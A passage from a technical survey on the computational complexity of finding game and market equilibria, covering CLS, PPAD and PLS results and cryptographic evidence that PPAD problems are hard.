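The problem is in PLS because p is a cost and g gives candidate improvements. It is also in PPAD because g has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and the cost does not change there.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that CLS is smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS. The only known complete problem for the intersection looked artificial. Its input is an instance of End-of-Line and an instance of a PLS-complete problem, and the task is to solve either one. Any problem in both classes reduces to it by translating the input into both instances, because a solution to either yields a solution to the original problem.

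### Gradient descent and the proof that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS

Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, disproved the conjecture. Gradient descent is the standard way to minimise a smooth function f. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which f falls fastest, and if a step leaves the permitted region, it moves to the nearest point inside. It can get stuck at a KKT point (named after William Karush, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker), where either the slope is zero or every direction that lowers f leads out of the region. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding an approximate KKT point is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even when f is defined on a square. Since gradient descent is a special case of continuous local search, CLS equals PPAD ∩ PLS.

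The proof reduces the artificial problem to gradient descent, using a PLS-complete problem called Iter. The input to Iter is a circuit C on the numbers from 1 to 2^n that moves 1 to a larger number and should never move a number down. The task is to find a number that C moves to a larger number, which C then leaves in place. If C(1) = 3, C(2) = 2, C(3) = 4 and C(4) = 4, the answer is 3.

Fearnley and colleagues divide the square into 2^n × 2^n blocks, and the blocks on the diagonal represent the vertices of the End-of-Line graph. Each edge is drawn as a path between two of these blocks. The function f falls along every edge to a higher-numbered vertex and rises along every edge to a lower-numbered one. If f instead fell steadily along the whole of each path in the graph, only the ends would be KKT points, but computing f would require knowing how far along its path a point lies, and no fast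 way to find this is known. Outside the paths, f slopes down towards the corner where the path from the given start begins.

This creates unwanted KKT points where a path turns around. If the path goes from vertex 1 to 6 and then to 4, for example, f falls until the path reaches 6 and then rises. At each such place, the construction inserts a labyrinth that encodes the Iter instance. Every number u that C moves up has a path in the labyrinth, and this path joins the path of C(u) unless C leaves C(u) in place. In that case C(u) has no path, so the path of u stops and creates a KKT point. Any KKT point in a labyrinth therefore gives a solution to Iter, and any other KKT point gives a solution to End-of-Line.

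The construction specifies f and its slope only on a fine grid, and polynomials fill the small squares in between. The proof must then show that these polynomials create no further KKT points. Symmetry reduces the 101 types of small square to four cases.

The theorem requires ε to be written in binary. If f takes values between 0 and 1, fewer than 1/ε steps can each lower it by more than ε, and this bound is polynomial in the input size if ε is written in unary. For convex functions, other algorithms run in polynomial time even when ε is in binary.

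Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete even with ε in unary. General games have no potential that limits the number of steps, and neither do min-max problems, in which one set of variables minimises a function while another maximises it. Fearnley and colleagues contrast their result with a theorem that min-max problems are PPAD-hard when the accuracy is given in unary.

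### Mixed equilibria of congestion games

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. They reduce from gradient descent on a square. Two teams choose points x and y, and everybody receives the same payoff,

−(distance between x and y)² + ε · φ(x),

where φ is the function to be maximised and ε is very small. The distance term keeps all the points that the teams use with positive probability close together. If φ rises in some direction, moving x a small distance t that way costs about t² and gains an amount proportional to t. For small enough t the gain is larger, so an equilibrium must be near a KKT point.

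The points need exponential accuracy, so one player cannot have an action for every possible value of a coordinate. Instead, each coordinate has one player per binary digit. Moving from 0111 to 1000 would require four players to switch at once, and none would gain by switching alone. Babichenko and Rubinstein add a veto player, who can make this move alone by replacing the end of the string with 011…1 or 100…0. Other players compute φ and its slope.

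The payoffs in their games depend on five players at a time. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved CLS-completeness for two simpler kinds of game. In a network congestion game with linear delays, the delay on each road is a constant times its number of users. In a network coordination game, the players are the vertices of a graph, and each edge gives its two players the same payoff, which depends only on their two actions. The result for coordination games holds even when each player has only two actions.

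The potential of a network coordination game contains products of different players' probabilities but no squares, so it always has a minimum where every probability is 0 or 1. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium, and the reduction must be able to extract a solution from that too. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan design the game so that a solution can be extracted from an equilibrium in two ways. If certain players randomise, their probabilities directly give a KKT point of the original function. If these players all use pure strategies, their choices form a local optimum of a discrete search problem, which also leads to a KKT point.

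When two players always receive the same payoff, finding an equilibrium is easy, because the largest entry in the payoff table is a pure equilibrium. If exchanging the players' actions also leaves the payoff unchanged, there is an equilibrium in which both use the same mixed strategy. Ghosh and Hollender proved in 2024 that finding one of these symmetric equilibria is CLS-complete.

### Lines with a potential: EOPL and UEOPL

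CLS can also be defined using only graphs. The problem End-of-Potential-Line is End-of-Line with an added circuit that assigns each vertex a whole number, called its potential. The potential is supposed to increase along every edge, and any edge where it doesn't increase counts as a solution. EOPL is the class of problems that reduce to End-of-Potential-Line. *Further Collapses in TFNP* (Göös, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) proved that EOPL equals PPAD ∩ PLS, and therefore CLS.

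The reduction again starts from a PLS instance and a PPAD instance. Paths in a PLS instance can merge, which End-of-Potential-Line does not allow, so the reduction uses the PPAD instance to hide the merging. Göös, Hollender and colleagues write the PPAD instance as a pairing of T + 1 objects with T others, which must contain a mistake that may be hard to find. Chaining many copies of this pairing reduces a large number of paths to a small number. Some paths must stop on the way, but finding where one stops solves the PPAD instance.

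Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Unique End of Potential Line*, defined the smaller class UEOPL for problems that should have only one solution. The graph is supposed to be a single line along which the potential rises. In addition to the ends of other lines, a solution can be two different vertices x and y on lines where the potential of y is at least that of x but below that of x's successor. Such a pair proves that the graph is not a single line with rising potential. Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues conjecture that UEOPL is smaller than EOPL, but this remains unproven.

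Solving a simple stochastic game, in which a token moves through a graph under the control of two players and chance, is in UEOPL. With a slight discount on future moves, the rules for updating the values of the vertices form a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer together and has exactly one fixed point. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for these games. The algorithm maintains a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, it moves one of the two faces in every dimension inwards by an eighth of the side length. To choose faces that are safe to move, it solves problems with half as many dimensions and combines the results by majority vote.

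This does not give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for all of UEOPL. Simple stochastic games always have unique values, whereas instances of UEOPL-complete problems may violate the uniqueness promise.

In supermodular games, a player's incentive to choose a higher action grows when others choose higher ones, and a pure equilibrium always exists. Finding one is equivalent to finding a fixed point of a monotone function on a grid, a problem in CLS. In *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem requires at least quasi-polynomial time if UEOPL satisfies a weak exponential-time hypothesis. They simplified and extended a reduction that an OpenAI model had found.

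### Equilibrium refinements

Some Nash equilibria are implausible. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two actions, and each earns 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But if each player had even a small chance of choosing the first action by mistake, both would prefer the first action.

Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium rules this out. It is a limit, as ε goes to 0, of strategies in which the players use every action with positive probability but play any action that isn't a best response with probability at most ε. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium also requires mistakes that are worse for the player to be much less likely than milder ones.

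In potential games, these refinements mostly belong to the same classes as Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2026) shows that finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium is PLS-complete for potential games with short descriptions. It also shows that finding a mixed equilibrium of either kind is in CLS for polymatrix potential games, where payoffs are sums over pairs of players. Together with the theorem of Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, this implies that the mixed problems are CLS-complete for network coordination games. None of these results needs an unproved assumption.

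Checking whether a given strategy profile is a perfect equilibrium is harder, however. It is NP-hard even in three-player games where all players always receive the same payoff.

### Correlated equilibria without a payoff table

Linear programming finds correlated equilibria only when each player has few enough actions to list. If an action is a route through a network or a plan for a whole card game, a player can have exponentially many. A polynomial-time algorithm can find ε-approximate correlated equilibria without a list when ε is constant, but *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* showed in October 2026 that a smaller ε can make the problem as hard as finding Nash equilibria.

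In its basic game, Alice chooses a point x and Bob a point y, both in a d-dimensional cube. Alice loses the squared distance between x and y, and Bob loses the squared distance between y and f(x), where f is a given function. If the mediator recommends x to Alice, her best choice is the average of the points Bob may have received, so x must equal this average. Likewise, each point recommended to Bob must be an average of values of f. Every point recommended to Alice is therefore a weighted average of values of f at such points. A finite set with this property is called a fixed set, and a fixed set with one point is a fixed point.

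The case of a cycle, in which f maps each point to the next, shows why fixed sets are hard to find. We can replace f with a slower version that moves every point only a fraction α of the way to its image under f. If α is small, the points of a short cycle of the slower version are close together, so they all move in nearly the same direction and by nearly the same distance. The movements around a cycle add up to zero, so each must be almost zero, and every point of the cycle is nearly a fixed point of f. For general fixed sets, the proof uses several copies of f with different values of α and requires the same weights in all of them.

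By the theorem, for every C there is a c such that finding a d^(−c)-correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard when the mediator may use at most d^C combinations. Without this limit, applying f repeatedly gives an approximate fixed set with about 1/ε points.

Computing an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, without further assumptions, for polytope games with ε written in binary. In these games, each player chooses a point from a region described by linear inequalities. The hardness result for ε = 1/N^c, where N is the length of the game's description, assumes PCP for PPAD, the conjecture that generalized circuits stay hard even if a small fraction of gates may fail. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem as open for games that unfold move by move, such as poker.

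Shared constraints can make correlated equilibria hard to find even if every player has only a few actions. In a generalized game, the strategies open to one player depend on what the others do, for example because all the players draw on a common budget. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that finding an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete for two players when 1/ε is polynomial in the size of the game. The problem remains PPAD-complete for coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to deviate before they hear their recommendation.

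The idea is simplest in a zero-sum game where Bob earns B and Alice earns −B. A constraint forces Alice to play each action with the same overall probability as Bob. Call these probabilities h, and write B(z) for Bob's payoff when both follow the mediator, and B(x, y) for his payoff when Alice plays x and Bob independently plays y. Alice's only permitted deviation is to play h independently, so B(z) ≤ B(h, h). Bob may deviate to any y, so B(h, y) ≤ B(z). Together these give

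B(h, y) ≤ B(h, h) for every y.

So h is a best response to itself and therefore a Nash equilibrium of a symmetric game with payoffs B. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Under PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time, the problem needs quasi-polynomial time for some constant ε, which matches the known algorithm.

### Market equilibria

In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets buy divisible goods, each with a supply of one unit. An equilibrium consists of prices and purchases such that every buyer gets the best bundle they can afford and every good sells out. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a budget of 1. Alice values apples at 2 and bread at 1, while Bob values both at 1. If each good costs 1, Alice buys all the apples, Bob buys all the bread, and the market clears.

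With linear utilities, finding a market equilibrium is in P. It becomes PPAD-complete if the value of an additional unit of a good can drop once a buyer has a certain amount of it. Deligkas and colleagues showed that the problem stays PPAD-hard when supply and demand may differ by any constant below 1/9, even if all buyers have the same budget.

They also studied buyers who accept bundles worth a fraction 1 − δ of the best one they can afford. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for δ = 1/2. PCP for PPAD implies that the problem is PPAD-hard for some smaller constant δ, and a hardness proof for a broad class of these markets would imply PCP for PPAD. Deligkas and colleagues proved hardness without using that theorem when δ is written in unary, and also for some constant δ when buyers may not spend money on goods that are worthless to them.

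Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a market for goods that people cannot divide, such as rooms in a dormitory. Everyone gets one unit of artificial money and buys probabilities of receiving each good, and each person's probabilities must add up to 1. If there are two rooms and two students prefer the same one, that room can cost 2 and the other nothing. Each student then buys a probability of 1/2 for each room, and a lottery decides who gets which.

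If each buyer assigns at most two different values to the goods, a strongly polynomial algorithm finds an exact equilibrium. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* proves that the problem is PPAD-complete with the three values 0, a and 1, for every fixed fraction a between 0 and 1, when the permitted error is a small constant divided by the number of buyers. Hardness for a constant error again relies on PCP for PPAD. Some markets with the values 0, 1/2 and 1 have only equilibria with irrational prices, so the exact problem belongs in FIXP, the class of exact fixed-point problems.

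### Classes by equilibrium notion

Each year is when the result in the middle column first appeared. Where the table lists two years, the first is for the class and the second for the other result.

| Equilibrium | Class | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, two players | P | 1979 |
| Correlated, full payoff table | P | 1979 |
| Nash, two players | PPAD-complete | 2005 |
| Nash, three or more players, exact | FIXP-complete | 2007 |
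| Pure, congestion games | PLS-complete | 2004 |
| Mixed, congestion games | CLS-complete | 2020 |
| Mixed, network coordination games | CLS-complete | 2026 |
| Symmetric, two players with identical payoffs | CLS-complete | 2024 |
| Values of simple stochastic games | in UEOPL; quasi-polynomial time | 2018; 2026 |
| Pure, supermodular games | in CLS; quasi-polynomial lower bound under a hypothesis about UEOPL | 2020; 2026 |
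| Pure perfect or proper, potential games | PLS-complete | 2026 |
| Mixed perfect or proper, network coordination games | CLS-complete | 2026 |
| Correlated, generalized games | PPAD-complete | 2025 |
| Correlated, polytope games, ε in binary | PPAD-complete | 2026 |
| Fisher market, linear utilities | P | 2002 |
| Fisher market, values that drop with quantity | PPAD-complete | 2009 |
| Fisher market, nearly optimal bundles, constant δ | PPAD-hard, using PCP for PPAD | 2026 |
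| Hylland–Zeckhauser, two values | P | 2020 |
| Hylland–Zeckhauser, values 0, a and 1, error proportional to 1/N for N buyers | PPAD-complete | 2026 |

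## 2015 to 2026: evidence that PPAD problems are hard

Proving that PPAD problems are NP-hard would imply that NP = coNP, and proving that they are hard without any assumption would imply that P ≠ NP. The evidence therefore comes from two other kinds of theorem. Some show that PPAD problems are hard for algorithms that can only evaluate the circuits in the input. Others show that a fast algorithm for End-of-Line, the problem of finding another end of a path in a huge directed graph, would break a cryptographic system.

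### Algorithms that can only evaluate the circuits

In 1989 Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved a lower bound for finding Brouwer fixed points. If an algorithm can only evaluate the function, the number of evaluations it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with both the digits of accuracy and the number of dimensions.

A similar bound holds for End-of-Line. Suppose the graph is a single path that starts at 00…0 and visits all N = 2^n vertices in random order, and the algorithm can ask for the neighbours of any vertex. Each question reveals at most two edges, so after q questions the known edges leave at least N − 1 − 2q pieces besides the one that contains the start. Each of these pieces is equally likely to come last on the path, so the next question finds the end with probability at most 2/(N − 1 − 2q). With n = 300, an algorithm that asks 10^36 questions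 finds the end with probability about 10^−54.

An algorithm that can read the circuits may do much better. A path in random order has no small circuit, so the graphs that small circuits describe must have some regularity, which an algorithm might exploit. If P = NP, for example, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the end from the circuits, even though the bound on the number of questions still holds.

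The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 also solves End-of-Line in fewer than 2^n steps if the total size of the circuits is proportional to n and n is large enough.

### Reductions that can only evaluate the circuits

Restricting reductions to those that only evaluate the circuits also makes it possible to separate subclasses of TFNP without proving P ≠ NP. Beame and colleagues began this work in the 1990s. *Randomized Separations in Black-Box TFNP* (Kiselev, 2026) reports that for any two of the classes PLS, PPP, PPA, PPAD and PPADS, researchers have now proved either that one contains the other or that no reduction that only evaluates the circuits exists. These theorems cover essentially all the methods in use because, as Robere points out, almost every known reduction between total search problems is of this kind.

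The proof that PPP does not reduce to PLS is one of the simplest. A PPP instance can be a function from N inputs to N − 1 outputs, with collisions as its solutions. A reduction to PLS amounts to a search with a small memory. At each step, the search looks up one output, and it may discard earlier ones to make room. Its next step depends only on the contents of its memory, and it must never return to an earlier state.

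Suppose an opponent chooses the outputs during the search and always picks one that differs from every output in the search's memory. The memory then never contains a collision. The opponent may contradict outputs that the search has forgotten, but this does not affect the search. The search must eventually stop, and its stopping point is a PLS solution for any function with the remembered outputs. This solution gives no answer to the original problem. The argument works even if the search can remember almost all the outputs.

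A reduction that makes random choices and sometimes fails could in principle be more powerful than a deterministic one. For example, LOSSY is the problem of finding a string that changes when one circuit compresses it and another expands the result. There are at most half as many compressed strings as original ones, so a random string is a solution with probability at least 1/2. But no deterministic algorithm that only evaluates the circuits can find a solution quickly.

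Kiselev proved that randomness gives no such advantage for the complete problems of PPP, PPA and PPAD. If one of them has no deterministic reduction to a given TFNP problem, it also has no randomised one, even one that is allowed to fail most of the time. When a reduction fails on some input, it has read only a few values, so it fails on every input containing those values. If most of a PPP instance is fixed at random without creating a collision, the rest is a smaller PPP instance, and the reduction must still fail on some way of completing it. Kiselev uses the symmetry of the problem to show that almost every random choice of the fixed part already contains values that make the reduction fail, so it fails on almost all inputs.

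### Search problems and proof systems

Many of these separations come from proof complexity, which studies how long proofs must be. A total search problem always has a solution, so the statements "x is not a solution", one for each candidate x, cannot all be true. Solving the problem means finding a false statement in this list. If reductions can only evaluate the circuits, then for several classes, a problem belongs to the class exactly when a particular proof system can efficiently refute the problem's list.

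For PLS, the proof system is resolution, which derives the clause "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x". Each clause in the proof can mention only a few variables, which correspond to the values that the small-memory search remembers.

For PPA the system adds up equations modulo 2 until it reaches 0 = 1. Take the equations

x + y = 1, y + z = 1, z + x = 1.

Each variable occurs twice, so modulo 2 the left sides add up to 0, while the right sides add up to 3, which is 1 modulo 2. At least one equation must therefore fail, whatever values the variables have. Finding a failing equation in a huge system of this kind is a problem in PPA.

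The proof system for PPAD does the same with ordinary whole numbers, and the length of a proof includes the size of its coefficients. A directed graph cannot have one vertex with one more outgoing than incoming edge while every other vertex has equal numbers of both. The sum of outgoing minus incoming edges over all vertices would then be 1, but each edge adds 1 at its start and subtracts 1 at its end, so the sum must be 0.

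PPADS corresponds to a stronger system called Sherali–Adams, again with a limit on the size of the coefficients. In 2022 Göös, Hollender and colleagues proved that low-degree refutations in this system need exponentially large coefficients for the principle behind PLS, so PLS does not reduce to PPADS. They also showed that PLS does not reduce to PPP. Robere knows of no standard proof system that corresponds to PPP.

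These separations show that proving two of the classes equal would require a new kind of reduction. They would all hold even if P equalled NP, so they are not evidence that any of the classes is hard.

### Turning a long computation into a path

Cryptography can provide evidence that PPAD problems are hard even for algorithms that read the circuits. Suppose a computation starts from a state x₀ and applies a fast step T times, where T is exponentially large, and nobody knows a shortcut to the final state. We can try to make each state a vertex and each step an edge, so that the final state is the end of the path.

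One difficulty is that strings that never occur in the computation may form paths of their own, whose ends are also solutions to End-of-Line. To prevent this, each state must come with a step number i and a short proof that the computation reaches it after exactly i steps. The circuits treat any string without a valid proof as an isolated vertex.

The other difficulty is that End-of-Line needs a predecessor circuit, and the steps may be hard to undo. The solution is to store a few earlier states in each vertex. For a computation with three steps, the path is as follows:

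| Vertex | Stored states |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ |
| 2 | x₀, x₁ |
| 3 | x₀, x₁, x₂ |
| 4 | x₀, x₂ |
| 5 | x₀, x₂, x₃ |

Each move adds or drops one state, and the state just before that one is present at both vertices. For example, the circuit goes from vertex 4 back to vertex 3 by recomputing x₁ from x₀. With k stored states besides x₀, the path reaches step 2^k − 1, so 300 stored states are enough for 2^300 − 1 steps.

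Anyone who finds another end of the path has found either the final state or a forged proof. It must also be hard to find two valid proofs for the same state, because the second proof could lead to an end elsewhere.

### Obfuscated programs

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen, 2015) gave the first proof of this kind that relied on a plausible form of program obfuscation. In its construction, the i-th state is the number i together with a tag, a string that looks random but depends on i and a secret key. The published program contains the key. Given i and its tag, the program checks the tag and returns the tag of i + 1. The program has to hide the key because anyone who knew it could compute the last tag immediately.

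Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. It also uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. *Revisiting the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan, 2015) explains that the obfuscation has to withstand quasi-polynomial-time attacks and the one-way functions have to withstand sub-exponential-time attacks. Later proofs need only ordinary obfuscation and ordinary one-way functions.

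In 2016 obfuscation was the only known basis for the hardness of PPAD, but many proposed obfuscation methods turned out to be insecure. Rosen, Segev and Shahaf call the attacks "devastating" in *Can PPAD Hardness be Based on Standard Cryptographic Assumptions?* (2016). In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed indistinguishability obfuscation from better-studied assumptions, one of which concerns elliptic curves.

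### Proofs about counting

In 2019 Arka Rai Choudhuri and colleagues replaced obfuscation with an interactive proof. The computation counts the satisfying assignments of a formula. This problem, called #SAT, is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A prover can use a method called sumcheck to convince a verifier that the count is correct.

For example, the formula "x or y" has three satisfying assignments. The polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 on these and 0 on the fourth assignment, so the prover claims that its values add up to 3. The prover sends the sum over y = 0 and y = 1 as the polynomial g(x) = x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3, picks a random number such as x = 5, and asks the prover to show that the sum over y at x = 5 is g(5) = 6. This is true because the two values are 5 and 1. A prover who claimed a count of 4 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials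 of degree 1 agree at no more than one point, so a random choice from a large range almost always exposes the false claim. With more variables, each round removes one variable.

The Fiat–Shamir method removes the verifier by replacing its random numbers with hashes of the messages so far, so the proof becomes a single string that anyone can check. This proof can also be built step by step. The sums for a few values of the first variable, each computed with its own proof, determine g. The hash gives the next number, and a proof of the sum at that number completes the proof for the whole formula. The earlier proofs can then be discarded, so the states stay short even though the number of steps is exponential.

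The end of the resulting path gives the number of satisfying assignments. This does not make End-of-Line NP-hard in the usual sense, which would imply NP = coNP. The argument requires only that forged proofs are hard to find, but they do exist, so the end of a path does not certify that a formula is unsatisfiable.

### From hash functions to lattices

Choudhuri and colleagues had to assume that hashing keeps sumcheck secure. Jawale and Khurana (2020), in *Lossy Correlation Intractability and PPAD Hardness from Sub-exponential LWE*, constructed a suitable hash function from learning with errors (LWE). LWE is the problem of solving many linear equations in the same unknowns, modulo a number q, when each result is slightly wrong. Without the errors, solving the equations would be routine. Regev connected LWE to lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice.

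Jawale and Khurana assume that LWE withstands sub-exponential attacks, those that take 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c > 0. In 2022 cryptographers combined LWE with iterated squaring, the problem of squaring a number T times modulo N faster than one step at a time. In *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025) need neither iterated squaring nor sub-exponential security. They assume that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm and make a further assumption from complexity theory that they describe as widely believed.

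### Which assumptions stand in December 2026

LWE has survived a year of intense attacks. In August 2026 Daniel Simon published a draft claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved within nine days that the algorithm cannot work. A working quantum algorithm would not have made LWE easy for ordinary computers, and the PPAD proofs only need LWE to be hard for those.

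In November 2026 Anthropic found a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some structured versions of LWE, whose equations follow an algebraic pattern. The PPAD proofs use the unstructured version, for which Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). New classical attacks that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also apply to structured lattices, but are only slightly faster than exponential. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026), from the same month, still treats the sub-exponential security of LWE as a common assumption.

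Assumptions from number theory are in more doubt. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They recommended a faster move to post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect and which are meant to replace systems that depend on factoring and discrete logarithms. Iterated squaring is easy for anyone who can factor N, because the factors let them shorten the exponent 2^T first.

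| Year | Assumptions behind the hardness of PPAD | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | obfuscation and one-way functions | many early methods broken; the 2020 construction uses elliptic curves |
| 2019 | #SAT is hard and hashing keeps sumcheck secure | LWE now provides the hash function |
| 2020 | #SAT is hard and LWE withstands sub-exponential attacks | stands |
| 2022 | LWE and iterated squaring are hard | in doubt if factoring is easier than expected |
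| 2025 | LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, and a complexity assumption | stands |

### Hardness with a random oracle

All of these proofs produce a single path with verified steps. Such instances belong to UEOPL, the class for problems that should have only one solution, so the proofs also apply to every class that contains UEOPL. Rosen and colleagues showed in 2016 that this approach cannot work with one-way functions or ordinary public-key encryption used only as black boxes, because any such construction must produce End-of-Line instances with a nearly exponential number of solutions.

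In November 2026 Fleming and colleagues proved that PPAD is hard in the random oracle model. In this model, everyone can evaluate the same random function, and nobody can predict its values without evaluating it. Cryptographers use it as an idealised hash function. Earlier work had shown that PPP, PWPP and PLS are hard in this model. The new theorem shows that a fast algorithm can generate random PPAD instances that any algorithm evaluating the function only polynomially many times has at most a tiny probability of solving. ChatGPT 6 found the proof, and the human authors then simplified it.

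For example, six points can form the pairs (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), which give eight sets with one point from each pair. Points 1, 2 and 3 are always blank, and points 4, 5 and 6 each get a random label of A, B or blank. The task is to find a set other than {1, 2, 3} in which no letter occurs exactly once. If points 4 and 5 are labeled A and point 6 is labeled B, the only solution is {3, 4, 5}, where A occurs twice and B never occurs.

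To see that a solution always exists, give each set the value

(1 − number of A's) × (1 − number of B's),

which is 0 exactly when some letter occurs once. Change the sign if the set contains an odd number of the points 4, 5 and 6, and add up the eight results. After multiplying out the brackets, each term depends on at most two points. At least one pair is then free, and exchanging its two points gives another set with the same term and the opposite sign. All terms therefore cancel, and the sum is 0 for every labelling. The set {1, 2, 3} contributes 1, so some other set must have a value other than 0. In the example, {3, 4, 5} contributes −1.

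The cancellation also gives the End-of-Line graph. Its vertices are the individual terms. One rule links equal terms with opposite signs in different sets, and another links terms with opposite signs within a set. Alternating between the rules traces paths. One path starts in {1, 2, 3}, and every other path end is in a set whose value is not 0, which is a solution.

The real construction has more letters and far larger sets, and adapts a family of sets that Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry designed to separate quantum from classical algorithms. With 100 letters and 260 points in each set, about 20 letters occur exactly once in a typical set, so sets in which no letter occurs exactly once are extremely rare. The sets also overlap so little that an algorithm limited in how many labels it reads can read a large part of only a few sets. In every other set, enough labels are still random to make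 a solution very unlikely.

PLS is also hard in this model. The complete problem for PPAD ∩ PLS asks for a solution to either a PPAD instance or a PLS instance, so it is hard on average too.

Fleming and colleagues proved the opposite for UEOPL: an algorithm with unlimited computing time needs only polynomially many evaluations of the random function. Following the path step by step would take exponentially many, so the algorithm jumps ahead. For any distant point on the path, either a few evaluations are enough to find the vertex there, or a search finds two different vertices that could both be there, which counts as a solution in UEOPL. This explains why the earlier methods, which all went through UEOPL, could not show that PPAD is hard in the random oracle model without a further assumption, such as the hardness of #SAT.

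Unlike a random function, a real hash function has a short program that an attacker can read, so a problem that is hard with a random function can become easy when a real hash function replaces the random one. Nobody has shown that the new PPAD instances stay hard with any particular hash function under a standard assumption.

### Reasons for doubt

Most cryptography requires at least one-way functions. If they exist and a further mild assumption holds, TFNP contains problems that are hard on average. But nobody has shown from one-way functions alone that PPAD, PLS or any other standard subclass of TFNP is hard, even in the worst case, and several theorems rule out restricted kinds of proof. A random oracle is a stronger assumption because it also provides tools that nobody knows how to build from one-way functions. As far as anyone knows, secure secret-key encryption could exist even if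 Nash equilibria are easy to find.

Practical experience also gives some reason for doubt. In 2004 Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham tested a simple algorithm on many kinds of games from the research literature, including two-player games with 300 actions each. The algorithm guesses which actions the players use, starting with small sets of similar size, and checks each guess with a linear program. It performed well against the Lemke–Howson algorithm, because many of the games have equilibria in which each player uses only one or two actions. A game of this size has only 90,000 pairs of single actions to check, compared with about 10^180 pairs of sets.

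Games with random payoffs are often easy for the same reason. If two players have n actions each, a pair of actions is a pure equilibrium when each action is the best response to the other, which happens with probability 1/n². There are n² pairs, so on average one is an equilibrium, and for large n about 63% of such games have at least one.

These results are consistent with the hardness proofs for PPAD, which concern the worst case or special distributions of instances. The Lemke–Howson algorithm and guessing which actions each player uses in equilibrium are both slow on some of Savani and von Stengel's games.
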